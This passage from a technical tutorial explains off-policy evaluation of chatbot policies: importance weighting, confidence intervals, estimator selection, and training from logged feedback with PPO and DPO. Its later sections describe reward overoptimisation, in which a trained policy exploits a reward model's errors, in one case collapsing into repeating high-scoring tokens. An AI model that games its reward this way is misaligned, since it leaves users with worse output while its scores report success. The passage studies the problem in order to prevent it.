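With 1,000 records, IPS estimates the target policy's value at 68.6% on average, which is below the logging policy's 69.0%, although the true value is 70.5%. The overall weights show no sign of this error. Their average is typically 0.98, with a standard error of 0.016, the ESS is 78% of the log, and no weight exceeds 1.5. Among fraud reports alone, the average weight is 0, which reveals the problem immediately. A more systematic check, which needs no ratings, is to run the target policy on the logged prompts and list every action it chooses that the logging policy had no chance of choosing.

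The developer recomputes the estimate at several caps to test how sensitive it is to clipping. For the refund policy, caps of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give average IPS estimates of 0.37, 0.44, 0.51 and 0.58. The steady rise shows how much the estimate depends on the records of reply c. This test is uninformative for the fraud example because the estimate is the same at any cap above 1.5.

None of these checks shows whether future prompts will resemble the logged ones. If half of the logged prompts are easy, with 90% approval, and half are hard, with 10%, the average is 50%. If only a third of next month's prompts are easy, the same policy will average 37%. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a reward model that falls back on a default prediction where the log covers the new data poorly. This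 method beat the alternatives in 72% of the paper's tests in which both contexts and policies could shift. Comparing the mix of prompts in the log with the mix in recent traffic is an easy first step.

### Recovering the value of a policy that really ran

The last check is to estimate the value of a policy whose value the developer already knows. The logging policy is a weak test for IPS, because all its weights are 1 and the estimate is just the average reward in the log. It does test the reward model, and on the search engine log it showed that the direct method overestimated the value by 21%. If a second policy ran over the same period, estimating its value tests the weights too.

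*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data for checking off-policy estimates. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a learning algorithm that tends to show an item more often the more likely it is to be the best. The dataset has about 26 million records from three campaigns. In the campaign covering all 80 items, the click rate was 0.35% under the random policy and 0.50% under Thompson sampling.

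The researchers used each policy's log to estimate the other policy's click rate. The table shows the typical error for this campaign in percentage points. The last row gives the error for the doubly robust estimator with optimistic shrinkage.

| Estimator | Random policy, 10,000 records | Random policy, 300,000 records | Thompson sampling, 10,000 records | Thompson sampling, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
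| IPS | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| SNIPS | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| With shrinkage | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.113 | 0.051 |

The two policies differ by 0.15 points, so with 10,000 records most of these errors are too large for a reliable comparison. With 300,000 records, every method except the direct method had an error of about a third of that gap or less. The direct method got worse with more data, and its error for Thompson sampling was as large as the gap. But in the women's campaign with 300,000 records, it was the most accurate method for Thompson sampling, with an error of 0.058 points against at least 0.152 for the others.

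A live test that showed random items on 300,000 page views would have a standard error of about 0.011 points, a third of the best off-policy error. The dataset also has only two policies, so we can't use it to test how well the estimators rank a long list of candidates. Some of the published figures for the smaller samples need correcting, because the errors for men's items in one direction are identical to those for women's items in the other.

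A chatbot developer can run the same test on any past experiment that assigned prompt templates or models at random. If estimates computed from one arm's log don't match the ratings observed in the other arm, the developer has little reason to trust that log's estimates for an untried policy.

### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval relies on the normal approximation. For IPS it is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

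where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards $w_i r_i$ in the log. This works when many records contribute to the estimate. With a few very large weights, a log that happens to lack them gives an estimate that is too low and also a value of $s$ that is too small.

Suppose the target policy always gives a reply that the logging policy gave 1% of the time, and half of users approve of that reply. Records with that reply have a weight of 100, and all others have a weight of 0. In 61% of logs with 100 records, no record shows an approval of that reply. The estimate and $s$ are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval contains the true value in only 39% of logs with 100 records, 87% of those with 1,000 and 95% of those with 10,000. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true value are too low, so this failure makes good new policies look bad.

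The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The developer draws $n$ records from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is convenient when an estimator's variance formula is complicated. But resampling can't produce a weight that the log doesn't contain, so when every weighted reward is 0, the bootstrap interval also runs from 0 to 0.

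Empirical likelihood does allow for records that are missing by chance. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2020), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, consider every distribution $Q$ of weights and rewards that could have produced the log and has an average weight of 1. A value $v$ belongs in the 95% interval if requiring the policy value to equal $v$ makes the log only moderately less likely:

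$$\max_{Q}\,\sum_i \log Q(w_i,r_i)\;-\max_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_Q[wr]=v}\,\sum_i \log Q(w_i,r_i)\;\le\;1.92$$

In the example, a log of 100 records with no matching reply has an average weight of 0. To bring the average up to 1, $Q$ must include some unseen records with a weight of 100, and their rewards could be anything. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, as it should when the log has no relevant data. If the log has one matching record and that user disapproved, the interval runs from 0 to 0.85, while the other two methods still give an interval from 0 to 0. The method requires the largest possible weight, which follows from the smallest propensity the system allows.

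Karampatziakis and his co-authors computed 2,400 intervals on data made from 40 classification datasets.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Typical width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The binomial method randomly rounds each weight to 0 or the maximum and each reward to 0 or 1, so its intervals are safe but very wide. Empirical likelihood has only a large-sample guarantee, though it also did well on small samples in simulations. It is a better default than the normal approximation when the largest weight isn't small compared with the number of records.

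All these intervals measure only random error. With 1,000 refund ratings and weights clipped at 3, the normal interval is typically 0.39 to 0.49, which excludes the true value of 0.58.

### Logs from a learning algorithm

Many logging policies change as they learn, which causes two further problems. The first is bias in averages and reward models. Suppose half of users approve of a reply. An algorithm tries it once, drops it if the user disapproves, and otherwise tries it once more. The reply's approval rate in the log is 0% half the time and 75% on average the other half, so it averages 37.5% instead of 50%. The average is too low because the algorithm stops collecting data after an early disapproval, when more data would tend to correct the estimate. Zhan and colleagues explain that the direct method inherits this bias.

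The doubly robust estimator remains unbiased if the log records the propensity used for each decision, but its usual confidence interval can be unreliable. If the algorithm that collected the data starts to choose the target policy's action only rarely, later records are much noisier. The timing of this change is random, so the amount of noise varies from run to run and the estimates may not follow a normal distribution.

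As mentioned earlier, Zhan and colleagues give less weight to records with weaker overlap. Let $\hat\Gamma_t$ be record $t$'s contribution to the doubly robust estimate, and let $\pi_t$ be the logging policy at that moment. The variance of the contribution is roughly proportional to

$$v_t = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{\pi_t(a \mid x)}$$

and the new estimate is the weighted average $\sum_t h_t\hat\Gamma_t / \sum_t h_t$. Setting $h_t = 1/v_t$ gives approximately the smallest variance. Setting $h_t = 1/\sqrt{v_t}$ gives every weighted contribution about the same variance, whatever the algorithm did, and this is what makes the normal interval valid again.

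For example, suppose the target policy always gives one reply, which the algorithm showed with probability 0.5 for the first 500 records and 0.02 for the last 500. Then $v_t$ rises from 2 to 50. If half of users approve and the reward model is accurate, the standard error is 8.1 percentage points with equal weighting, 3.7 with $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ and 3.1 with $1/v_t$. Discarding the last 500 records would give 3.2, so those records add very little to the evaluation of this policy.

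The proof for the weights $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ requires that no action's propensity fall faster than about $1/\sqrt t$ and that the algorithm settle into similar behaviour in every run, whatever the early rewards. Zhan and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of 7,000 records each, with four actions and a lower minimum propensity than the proof allows. When the actions differed in quality, the weighted estimates still had correct 95% intervals, which were narrower than those of the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When all actions were equally good, only the $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ weights gave correct intervals. A version that also varied the weights by context had smaller errors but incorrect intervals. On many of 86 classification datasets, adaptive weighting halved the doubly robust estimator's error.

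Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If a developer checks after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 19% of the time.

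A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value, at every sample size, with 95% probability. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed value $v$, starting with $1:

$$K_n(v) = \prod_{i=1}^n \big(1 + \lambda_i\,(w_i r_i - v)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier records but not on record $i$, and must be small enough that the gambler can't go into debt. If $v$ is the true value, the game is fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval contains every $v$ for which the gambler hasn't reached 20 dollars. It stays valid when the logging policy learns from earlier rewards, because each bet on the true value is still fair given the past. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) finds that these intervals are not much wider than ordinary ones in practice. These intervals suit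 a developer who collects ratings until the answer is clear.

### Ratings that share a prompt or a rater

The standard formulas treat every record as independent, but human ratings often come in groups. One rater may judge dozens of responses, and several people may judge responses to the same prompt. Suppose 50 raters give 20 ratings each, and differences in how strict the raters are account for 10% of the variance. The variance of the average is then $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times what the formula gives. With 60% approval, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.5.

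The remedy is to resample whole groups. To allow for differences between raters, the developer draws 50 raters with replacement and keeps all of each rater's ratings, counting a rater drawn twice as two people. Resampling prompts works the same way. If both matter, the developer can draw raters and prompts separately, then weight each rating by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. For example, a rating counts six times if its rater was drawn twice and its prompt three times. Resampling both tends to make the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

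Resampling only the raters is enough for a claim about these particular prompts, but a claim about future users requires resampling the prompts too. When comparing two policies, the developer should use the same resampled raters and prompts for both, so that a strict rater who judged both policies equally often has little effect on the estimated difference between them. With only five raters, resampling can't show how much other raters would differ, even if the same five people provide thousands more ratings.

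### Choosing an estimator without the true value

In the Open Bandit results, the best estimator changed with the campaign, the direction and the sample size, which makes it hard for a developer to choose one. The estimator's settings also affected the error. For the random policy, the estimator with shrinkage had an error of 0.096 points with the strongest shrinkage, 0.025 with the best setting and 0.032 with the setting an automatic rule picked.

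*Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) proposes SLOPE, a method for choosing among estimators. SLOPE orders the estimators from noisiest to most precise and assumes that bias increases in the same order. In the paper's experiments, the interval around each estimate extends four standard errors on either side. SLOPE picks the last estimator for which its interval and all the earlier ones share at least one value. If a more precise estimator disagrees with the earlier ones by more than noise can explain, it must be biased.

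With 1,000 refund ratings, the intervals are typically 0.42 to 0.74 for IPS, 0.34 to 0.54 with weights clipped at 3, and 0.20 to 0.30 with weights clipped at 1. The first two overlap and the third overlaps neither, so SLOPE selects clipping at 3, which has a bias of −0.14. It typically switches to IPS only at about 3,700 ratings, although IPS has the smaller mean squared error from about 50 onwards. SLOPE's error is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the best available bound, but the constant is about 20 for these three estimators.

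SLOPE performed better in practice than this example suggests. On problems with continuous actions, it beat every fixed setting overall. In 106 reinforcement learning tests, it was significantly better than the main competing selection method in 25% and significantly worse in 16%. Its main limitation is that it requires the estimators to be ordered by bias, and nobody knows in advance whether a particular reward model is more biased than a particular cap on the weights.

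Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe two methods that don't need this order. If several policies produced the log, a developer can treat one of them as the target and choose the estimator that most accurately estimates its known value. But that estimator may not be the best one for the real target. The second method, PAS-IF, therefore uses a neural network to split the log into two parts that differ roughly as the logging and target policies do.

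Their own proposal adapts cross-validation, the standard way to choose between models in machine learning. It splits the log at random, computes each candidate estimate on one part, and compares it with an IPS or doubly robust estimate on the other. After ten splits, it picks the candidate with the lowest average squared difference plus one standard deviation. The comparison estimate is noisy, but the method uses the variances of the two estimates to set the sizes of the parts so that this noise adds the same amount to every candidate's expected score.

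On nine classification datasets, cross-validation avoided selecting the worst of IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, and on average it beat SLOPE and PAS-IF. When it selected both the estimator and its settings, its mean squared error was about a tenth of PAS-IF's. Rules for a single estimator generally did best where they existed. One such rule caps weights at $\sqrt n$, or about 32 for 1,000 records, and would clip none of the refund weights.

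Every split comes from the same log, so cross-validation can't detect when the whole log is unrepresentative by chance. In the ten-record refund log, the IPS estimates on the held-out parts centre on 1.24, which would make the direct method's fairly accurate estimate of 0.54 look wrong. With long text, the weights are too unequal to give a trustworthy estimate to compare against.

### Predicting where estimates will be poor

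A developer may also want to know which prompts or datasets will give poor estimates. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, propose DataCOPE, which fits an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random starting points or samples. With $\theta$ standing for one model in the ensemble, the total uncertainty about a reward splits into two parts:

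$$\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x,a) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x,a,\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[r \mid x,a,\theta]\big)$$

The first part is disagreement between the models, and the second is the noise they predict in the reward. If every model predicts 50% approval, disagreement is 0 and noise is 0.25. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, disagreement is 0.16 and noise is 0.09. More ratings should help when the models disagree like this, but not when they all predict 50%.

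On two medical datasets, the two parts together had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with the errors of six estimators. These were errors on individual cases, though, and noise in individual outcomes largely averages out in a policy's value. On the breast cancer data, the correlation for SNIPS was 0.94 with both parts but only 0.49 with disagreement alone, so the high correlation there is weak evidence of the error in the policy's estimated value. On the diabetes data, disagreement alone correlated with the errors nearly as strongly as both parts together.

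Sun and colleagues also tested DataCOPE on US liver transplants. The target policy was MELD, a rule for allocating livers introduced in 2002, and the reward was the recipient's survival time. In data from before 2000, the ensemble's predictions disagreed most for a group of patients who tended to have a large "weight difference", one of the recorded features. For this group, disagreement was 1.8 times the overall level and estimation error was 1.3 times the overall level. With data collected under MELD itself, these ratios fell to 1.25 and 1.04. The method can thus help evaluators find subgroups they might not have thought to check.

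For reward modelling, they built nine preference datasets from the responses of three language models, each in three versions. They then measured how often a reward model trained on each dataset picked the wrong one of two new responses from a target model. A separate reward model, rather than people, determined which response was correct. For three target models, the correlation between disagreement and error rate across the nine datasets was 0.89 to 0.90, and 0.93 to 0.99 with three times as much data.

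Choosing the dataset with the lowest disagreement works less well than the correlations suggest. The same dataset had the lowest disagreement for all three target models, at both data sizes, but it had the lowest error for only one of them. For the other two, its error was up to 1.1 percentage points above the lowest. The results therefore don't show that DataCOPE can match a dataset to a particular target model.

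Disagreement also doesn't reliably indicate how large the error is. Tripling the data lowered disagreement in all 27 combinations of dataset and target model, but the error rate rose in 15 of them. Models trained on the same data with the same text embeddings can agree and all be wrong. Disagreement is useful for ranking datasets of equal size, but measuring the error still requires an audit with human labels on the new model's responses.

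## Selecting and training policies with off-policy estimates

Developers usually estimate policy values to choose between policies, and choosing the one with the highest estimate introduces an error. Even if the estimate for every candidate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen candidate is too high on average.

### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose a chatbot's developer compares twenty prompt templates that all have a true approval rate of 60%, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest estimate averages 65.6%. With five templates it averages 63.5%, and with a hundred it averages 67.5%. Estimates from a single log share records, so their errors tend to be positively correlated, which reduces the overestimate. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair reduces it by about 30%.

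Real candidates differ in quality. If their true rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the template with the highest estimate has a true rate of 62.1% on average, so choosing it is worthwhile. But its estimate averages 66.7%, so the improvement over the mean looks about three times as large as it is.

The simplest remedy is to choose the template with one half of the log and estimate its value with the other. Choosing with half the data is less reliable, so the winner's true rate averages 61.6% instead of 62.1%, but the estimate from the other half is unbiased. It stays unbiased only if the developer uses that held-out half once. A developer who gets a disappointing result and then tests ten more templates on the same half is using it for selection too.

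Unequal noise causes a worse problem. Suppose one template stays close to the logged data and has a true rate of 62% and a standard error of 1 point, while ten unusual templates each have a true rate of 55% and a standard error of 8 points. Choosing the highest estimate picks one of the ten worse templates about 87% of the time. Ranking by a lower confidence bound, such as the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors, reduces this to about 10%.

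A drawback of choosing by lower bounds is that it favors familiar templates. An unusual template with a true rate of 75% and the same noise would beat the familiar one only about 57% of the time. The 95% probability also applies to each candidate's bound separately. For twenty bounds to hold at once with that probability, the margin has to grow from 1.64 to about 2.81 standard errors.

### Counterfactual risk minimisation

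Training a policy on a log means selecting from a practically unlimited set of candidates, so the optimiser has far more chances to pick a policy whose value is overestimated. On the log of ten refund ratings, the fixed policy with the highest IPS estimate always sends reply c, and its estimated approval rate is 200%.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, explain why maximising the IPS estimate is a poor way to train a policy. One reason is that the result depends on how the developer defines the reward. If the ten records contained no c, IPS would estimate both c's approval rate and its disapproval rate at 0%. A developer who maximises approval would then never send c, and one who minimises disapproval would always send it, although the log holds no information about c.

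They recommend scaling rewards from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. IPS then scores any action missing from the log as 0, the same as the worst outcome, so moving to untried actions can't raise the estimated reward.

The other reasons are large weights, which they clip at a threshold $M$, and the fact that some policies have much noisier estimates than others. They therefore subtract a penalty for noise:

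$$\max_{\pi}\; \hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat V_M$ is the clipped IPS estimate and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards. This is the lower confidence bound from the previous example, with the width $\lambda$ left for the developer to set. The justification is a theorem that holds for every policy in the chosen class at once, with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

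$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V_M(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,Q}{n}} - \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}, \qquad Q = \log\frac{10\,\mathcal N}{\gamma}$$

$\mathcal N$ measures how many noticeably different policies the class contains. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the margin shrinks like $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. However, the constants are too large for the bound's numerical value to be useful. With 1,000 ratings, weights capped at 10 and $\gamma = 0.05$, the last term alone is at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, developers choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data.

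In the refund ratings, always sending c has an estimated approval rate of 200% with a standard error of 133 points, and always sending a has an estimate of 43% with a standard error of 22 points. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.4, the penalty makes the objective higher for a than for c, even though c's true approval rate is 70% and a's is 40%. That caution is reasonable because c has only two ratings.

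Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four public datasets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a classifier trained on 5% of the data, and the feedback was only the number of wrong labels, not which labels were wrong. They held out a quarter of each log to choose the settings. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item.

| Dataset | Logging policy | Clipped IPS | With the variance penalty | Trained on the correct labels |
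|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty gave a statistically significant improvement on every dataset, but the improvement was large only on TMC. On the others, clipped IPS without the penalty achieved most of the gain over the logging policy. The penalty mattered more with a faster, noisier optimiser. On Scene, clipped IPS then scored 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while the penalised version scored 1.143 (lower is better).

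The researchers also made the logging policy less and less random. The method kept finding better policies until logging was almost deterministic. It then only matched a version of the logging policy that always picks its top choice. This failure is safe because the method could instead have favoured actions with no data.

### Early human feedback in translation

Machine translation was an early test of these ideas on text. Commercial translation systems show users only their most probable translation, so their logs are deterministic. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, trained on deterministic logs anyway, using simulated feedback, and improved translations by up to 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

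*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) analyses how the training objectives can fail. With a deterministic log, every propensity is 1, so IPS becomes the average of each rating multiplied by the new model's probability of the logged translation. If all ratings are positive, the model maximises this average by reproducing every logged translation, including the bad ones.

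Self-normalising fixes this fault but introduces another, because a model can score well while almost never producing the good translations in the log. Suppose a log holds two good translations of different sentences, rated 5 and 4. A model that reproduces each with probability 0.9 scores 4.5, while one that reproduces them with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 scores 4.99. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler combined self-normalisation with a reward model, which also predicts ratings for translations missing from the log.

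Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, moved from simulations to real eBay users. Visitors to the Spanish site could rate translated product titles from one to five stars, and the researchers collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with each other.

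The starting model had never seen product titles. The table compares ways of training it further.

| Training | Uses the ratings | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.38 |
| Self-normalised ratings | Yes | 28.19 |
| The same with shuffled ratings | No | 28.19 |
| Doubly robust version | Yes | 28.41 |
| Imitating all logged translations | No | 34.47 |
| Imitating those with five stars | Yes | 34.35 |

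Shuffling the ratings made no difference, so the model learned nothing from them. Imitating the old system's translations helped a great deal, and it helped just as much when the researchers ignored the ratings.

Clicks were more informative because a user's Spanish search query shows which words that user would choose. When a user clicked, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded translations that used words from the query. Training with this reward gave a BLEU score of 34.52, compared with 34.39 for imitating the same log without it. The share of translated words that matched the query rose from 63% to 68%. The gain in BLEU over the starting model therefore came almost entirely from the logged translations, while the feedback mainly increased the use of query words, which the reward measured.

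The doubly robust training run also produced an early case of reward overoptimisation. The reward model's average score for the translations rose from 53.9 to 55.4, while BLEU stayed the same and the translations needed more editing to match a reference. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults. Its predictions correlated only weakly (0.12) with users' ratings.

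### Maximising the reward model's errors

Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$ be the amount by which a reward model overrates a response. The direct-method estimate of a policy's value is then

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,e(x,y)\,]$$

RLHF maximises this estimate, which is the sum of true quality and the reward model's error. Early in training, the two models are close and the reward model is fairly accurate, so quality rises. Later, the easiest way to raise the estimate may be to find responses that the reward model overrates more.

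For example, suppose response length $\ell$ is scaled so that the reference policy's responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the true reward is $\ell - \ell^2/4$, so people prefer longer answers up to a length of 2 and then like them less. A linear reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses gives 1 more point for each unit of length. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy's responses under this reward model have a mean length of $1/\beta$ and the same standard deviation as before.

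| $\beta$ | Average length | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, while true quality rises and then falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same pattern in language models, crediting Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They also introduced a way to study it that replaces people with a large "gold" reward model. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's choices, and the gold model then scores the trained policy, so researchers can see the two scores diverge without paying for human labels.

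Overoptimisation remains a practical problem in later work. When Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, an overconfident reward model made the policy collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens, despite the KL penalty. They avoided this by using a low learning rate and an earlier version of the reward model, taken after one pass through the data instead of three.

### What the KL penalty controls

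The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain meaningless phrase once in a million responses, and the reward model gives it 10 points more than everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy writes it 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.7$ the figure is 62%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is 99.8%.

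Before training, the reward model looks accurate. If this phrase is its only mistake, its typical error on the reference policy's responses is 0.01. Raters who judged 10,000 of those responses would have a 99% chance of never seeing the phrase.

The penalty guarantees that the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed its estimated gain divided by $\beta$. But a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a million has a KL divergence of only $\log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of how rare the response was. A large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the resulting penalty. So the KL penalty keeps the policy near the data on average, but whether this keeps the estimate accurate depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are.

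The chi-squared divergence charges far more for rare responses. It is the average squared importance weight under the reference policy, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] - 1$$

A policy that always produced the meaningless phrase would have a chi-squared divergence of 999,999 from the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the log, $1+\chi^2$ is roughly the number of records divided by the effective sample size, so limiting chi-squared keeps the policy close enough to the reference to evaluate from the log.

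### Pessimism and coverage

Chi-squared appears in an error bound from the analysis of pairwise comparisons. If the reward model's typical error on the log is $\varepsilon$, its estimate for a policy is off by at most

$$u(\pi) = \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Pessimism means choosing the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the lower bound $\hat V(\pi) - u(\pi)$. For any other policy $\pi'$, including the best one,

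$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - u(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi') - u(\pi') \;\ge\; V(\pi') - 2\,u(\pi')$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The margin $u(\hat\pi)$ does not appear in the result, so the log only needs to cover one good policy well for the trained policy to be nearly as good.

Maximising $\hat V$ without the margin gives a weaker guarantee, $V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi') - u(\pi') - u(\hat\pi)$. The last term can be very large, because an optimiser tends to select policies that the reward model overrates. Preventing this would require a log that covers every policy the optimiser might reach. For the meaningless phrase, the margin is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$ points, which exactly cancels the false gain.

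With long text, this form of pessimism rules out nearly every change to the policy. In the earlier example, two models' token probabilities typically differ by about 10%. Over 1,000 tokens, their KL divergence is only about 5, but their chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 would then have a margin of 7.4 points, which is larger than most real improvements in reward. This helps explain the appeal of the KL penalty, which still allows useful changes to long responses.

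An ensemble of reward models gives a rougher but more usable margin. The developer trains several models and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average score. "Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling" cites several papers in which training with ensembles gave better results. But if every model overrates a phrase by the same amount, they don't disagree, so the margin is zero.

### PPO and DPO

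Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for maximising the reward model's score. It repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the policy a little to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The new responses have no human labels to correct the scores, so the policy also learns from the reward model's errors.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the logged pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

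$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $y^w$ and $y^l$ are the chosen and rejected responses:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log w(y^w) - \beta \log w(y^l)\big)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A policy that makes the chosen response five times as likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged has the same loss as a policy that halves the chosen response's probability and divides the rejected one's by ten. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which people may never have judged. DPO therefore has a coverage problem too, even though it never queries a reward model outside the log.

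Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds on how far each method's policy can fall short of the best policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Their own method, doubly robust preference optimisation, trains a policy to maximise a doubly robust estimate of its win rate.

| Method | Effect of errors in the reward model | Effect of using the wrong reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Added in full | None in the bound |
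| DPO | Has no separate reward model | Added in full |
| Doubly robust | Multiplied by the reference policy's error | Multiplied by the reward model's error |

"Wrong" here means that the reference policy in the formula differs from the policy that wrote the logged responses. This is common with public datasets, which often contain responses from models the developer doesn't have. Like their result on evaluation, the bounds require limited importance weights, here for every candidate policy in training. This makes them of little use for long text.

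Neither PPO nor DPO performs better in every experiment. In "Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling", PPO had a win rate of 62.9% against reference summaries with a model of 1 billion parameters, compared with 43.7% for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, DPO was ahead by 64.8% to 47.3%, though only in a single run. DPO also did better when there were few labelled pairs, but it got worse with longer training.

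### Correcting the reward model during training

If overoptimisation comes from using a reward model on responses unlike its training data, refitting it for the current policy should help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this idea with the importance-weighted refitting described earlier. After each stage of PPO, the researchers refit the reward model without new human labels and start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

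The main test used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with reference summaries. The starting model wrote about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one in each pair. The same gold model then judged how often the trained policy's summaries beat the reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate over three random seeds rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with three stages, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points respectively.

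Single runs in other settings gave mostly consistent results. The win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 80.5% to 89.6% with a different base model. On short chatbot requests, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting added about a fifth to the training time.

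So the procedure probably works in this kind of test. It is much less clear whether it works for the stated reason, because the researchers ran each ablation (a test with parts of the method left out) only once.

| Training | Wins against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting its optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring KL from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
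| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

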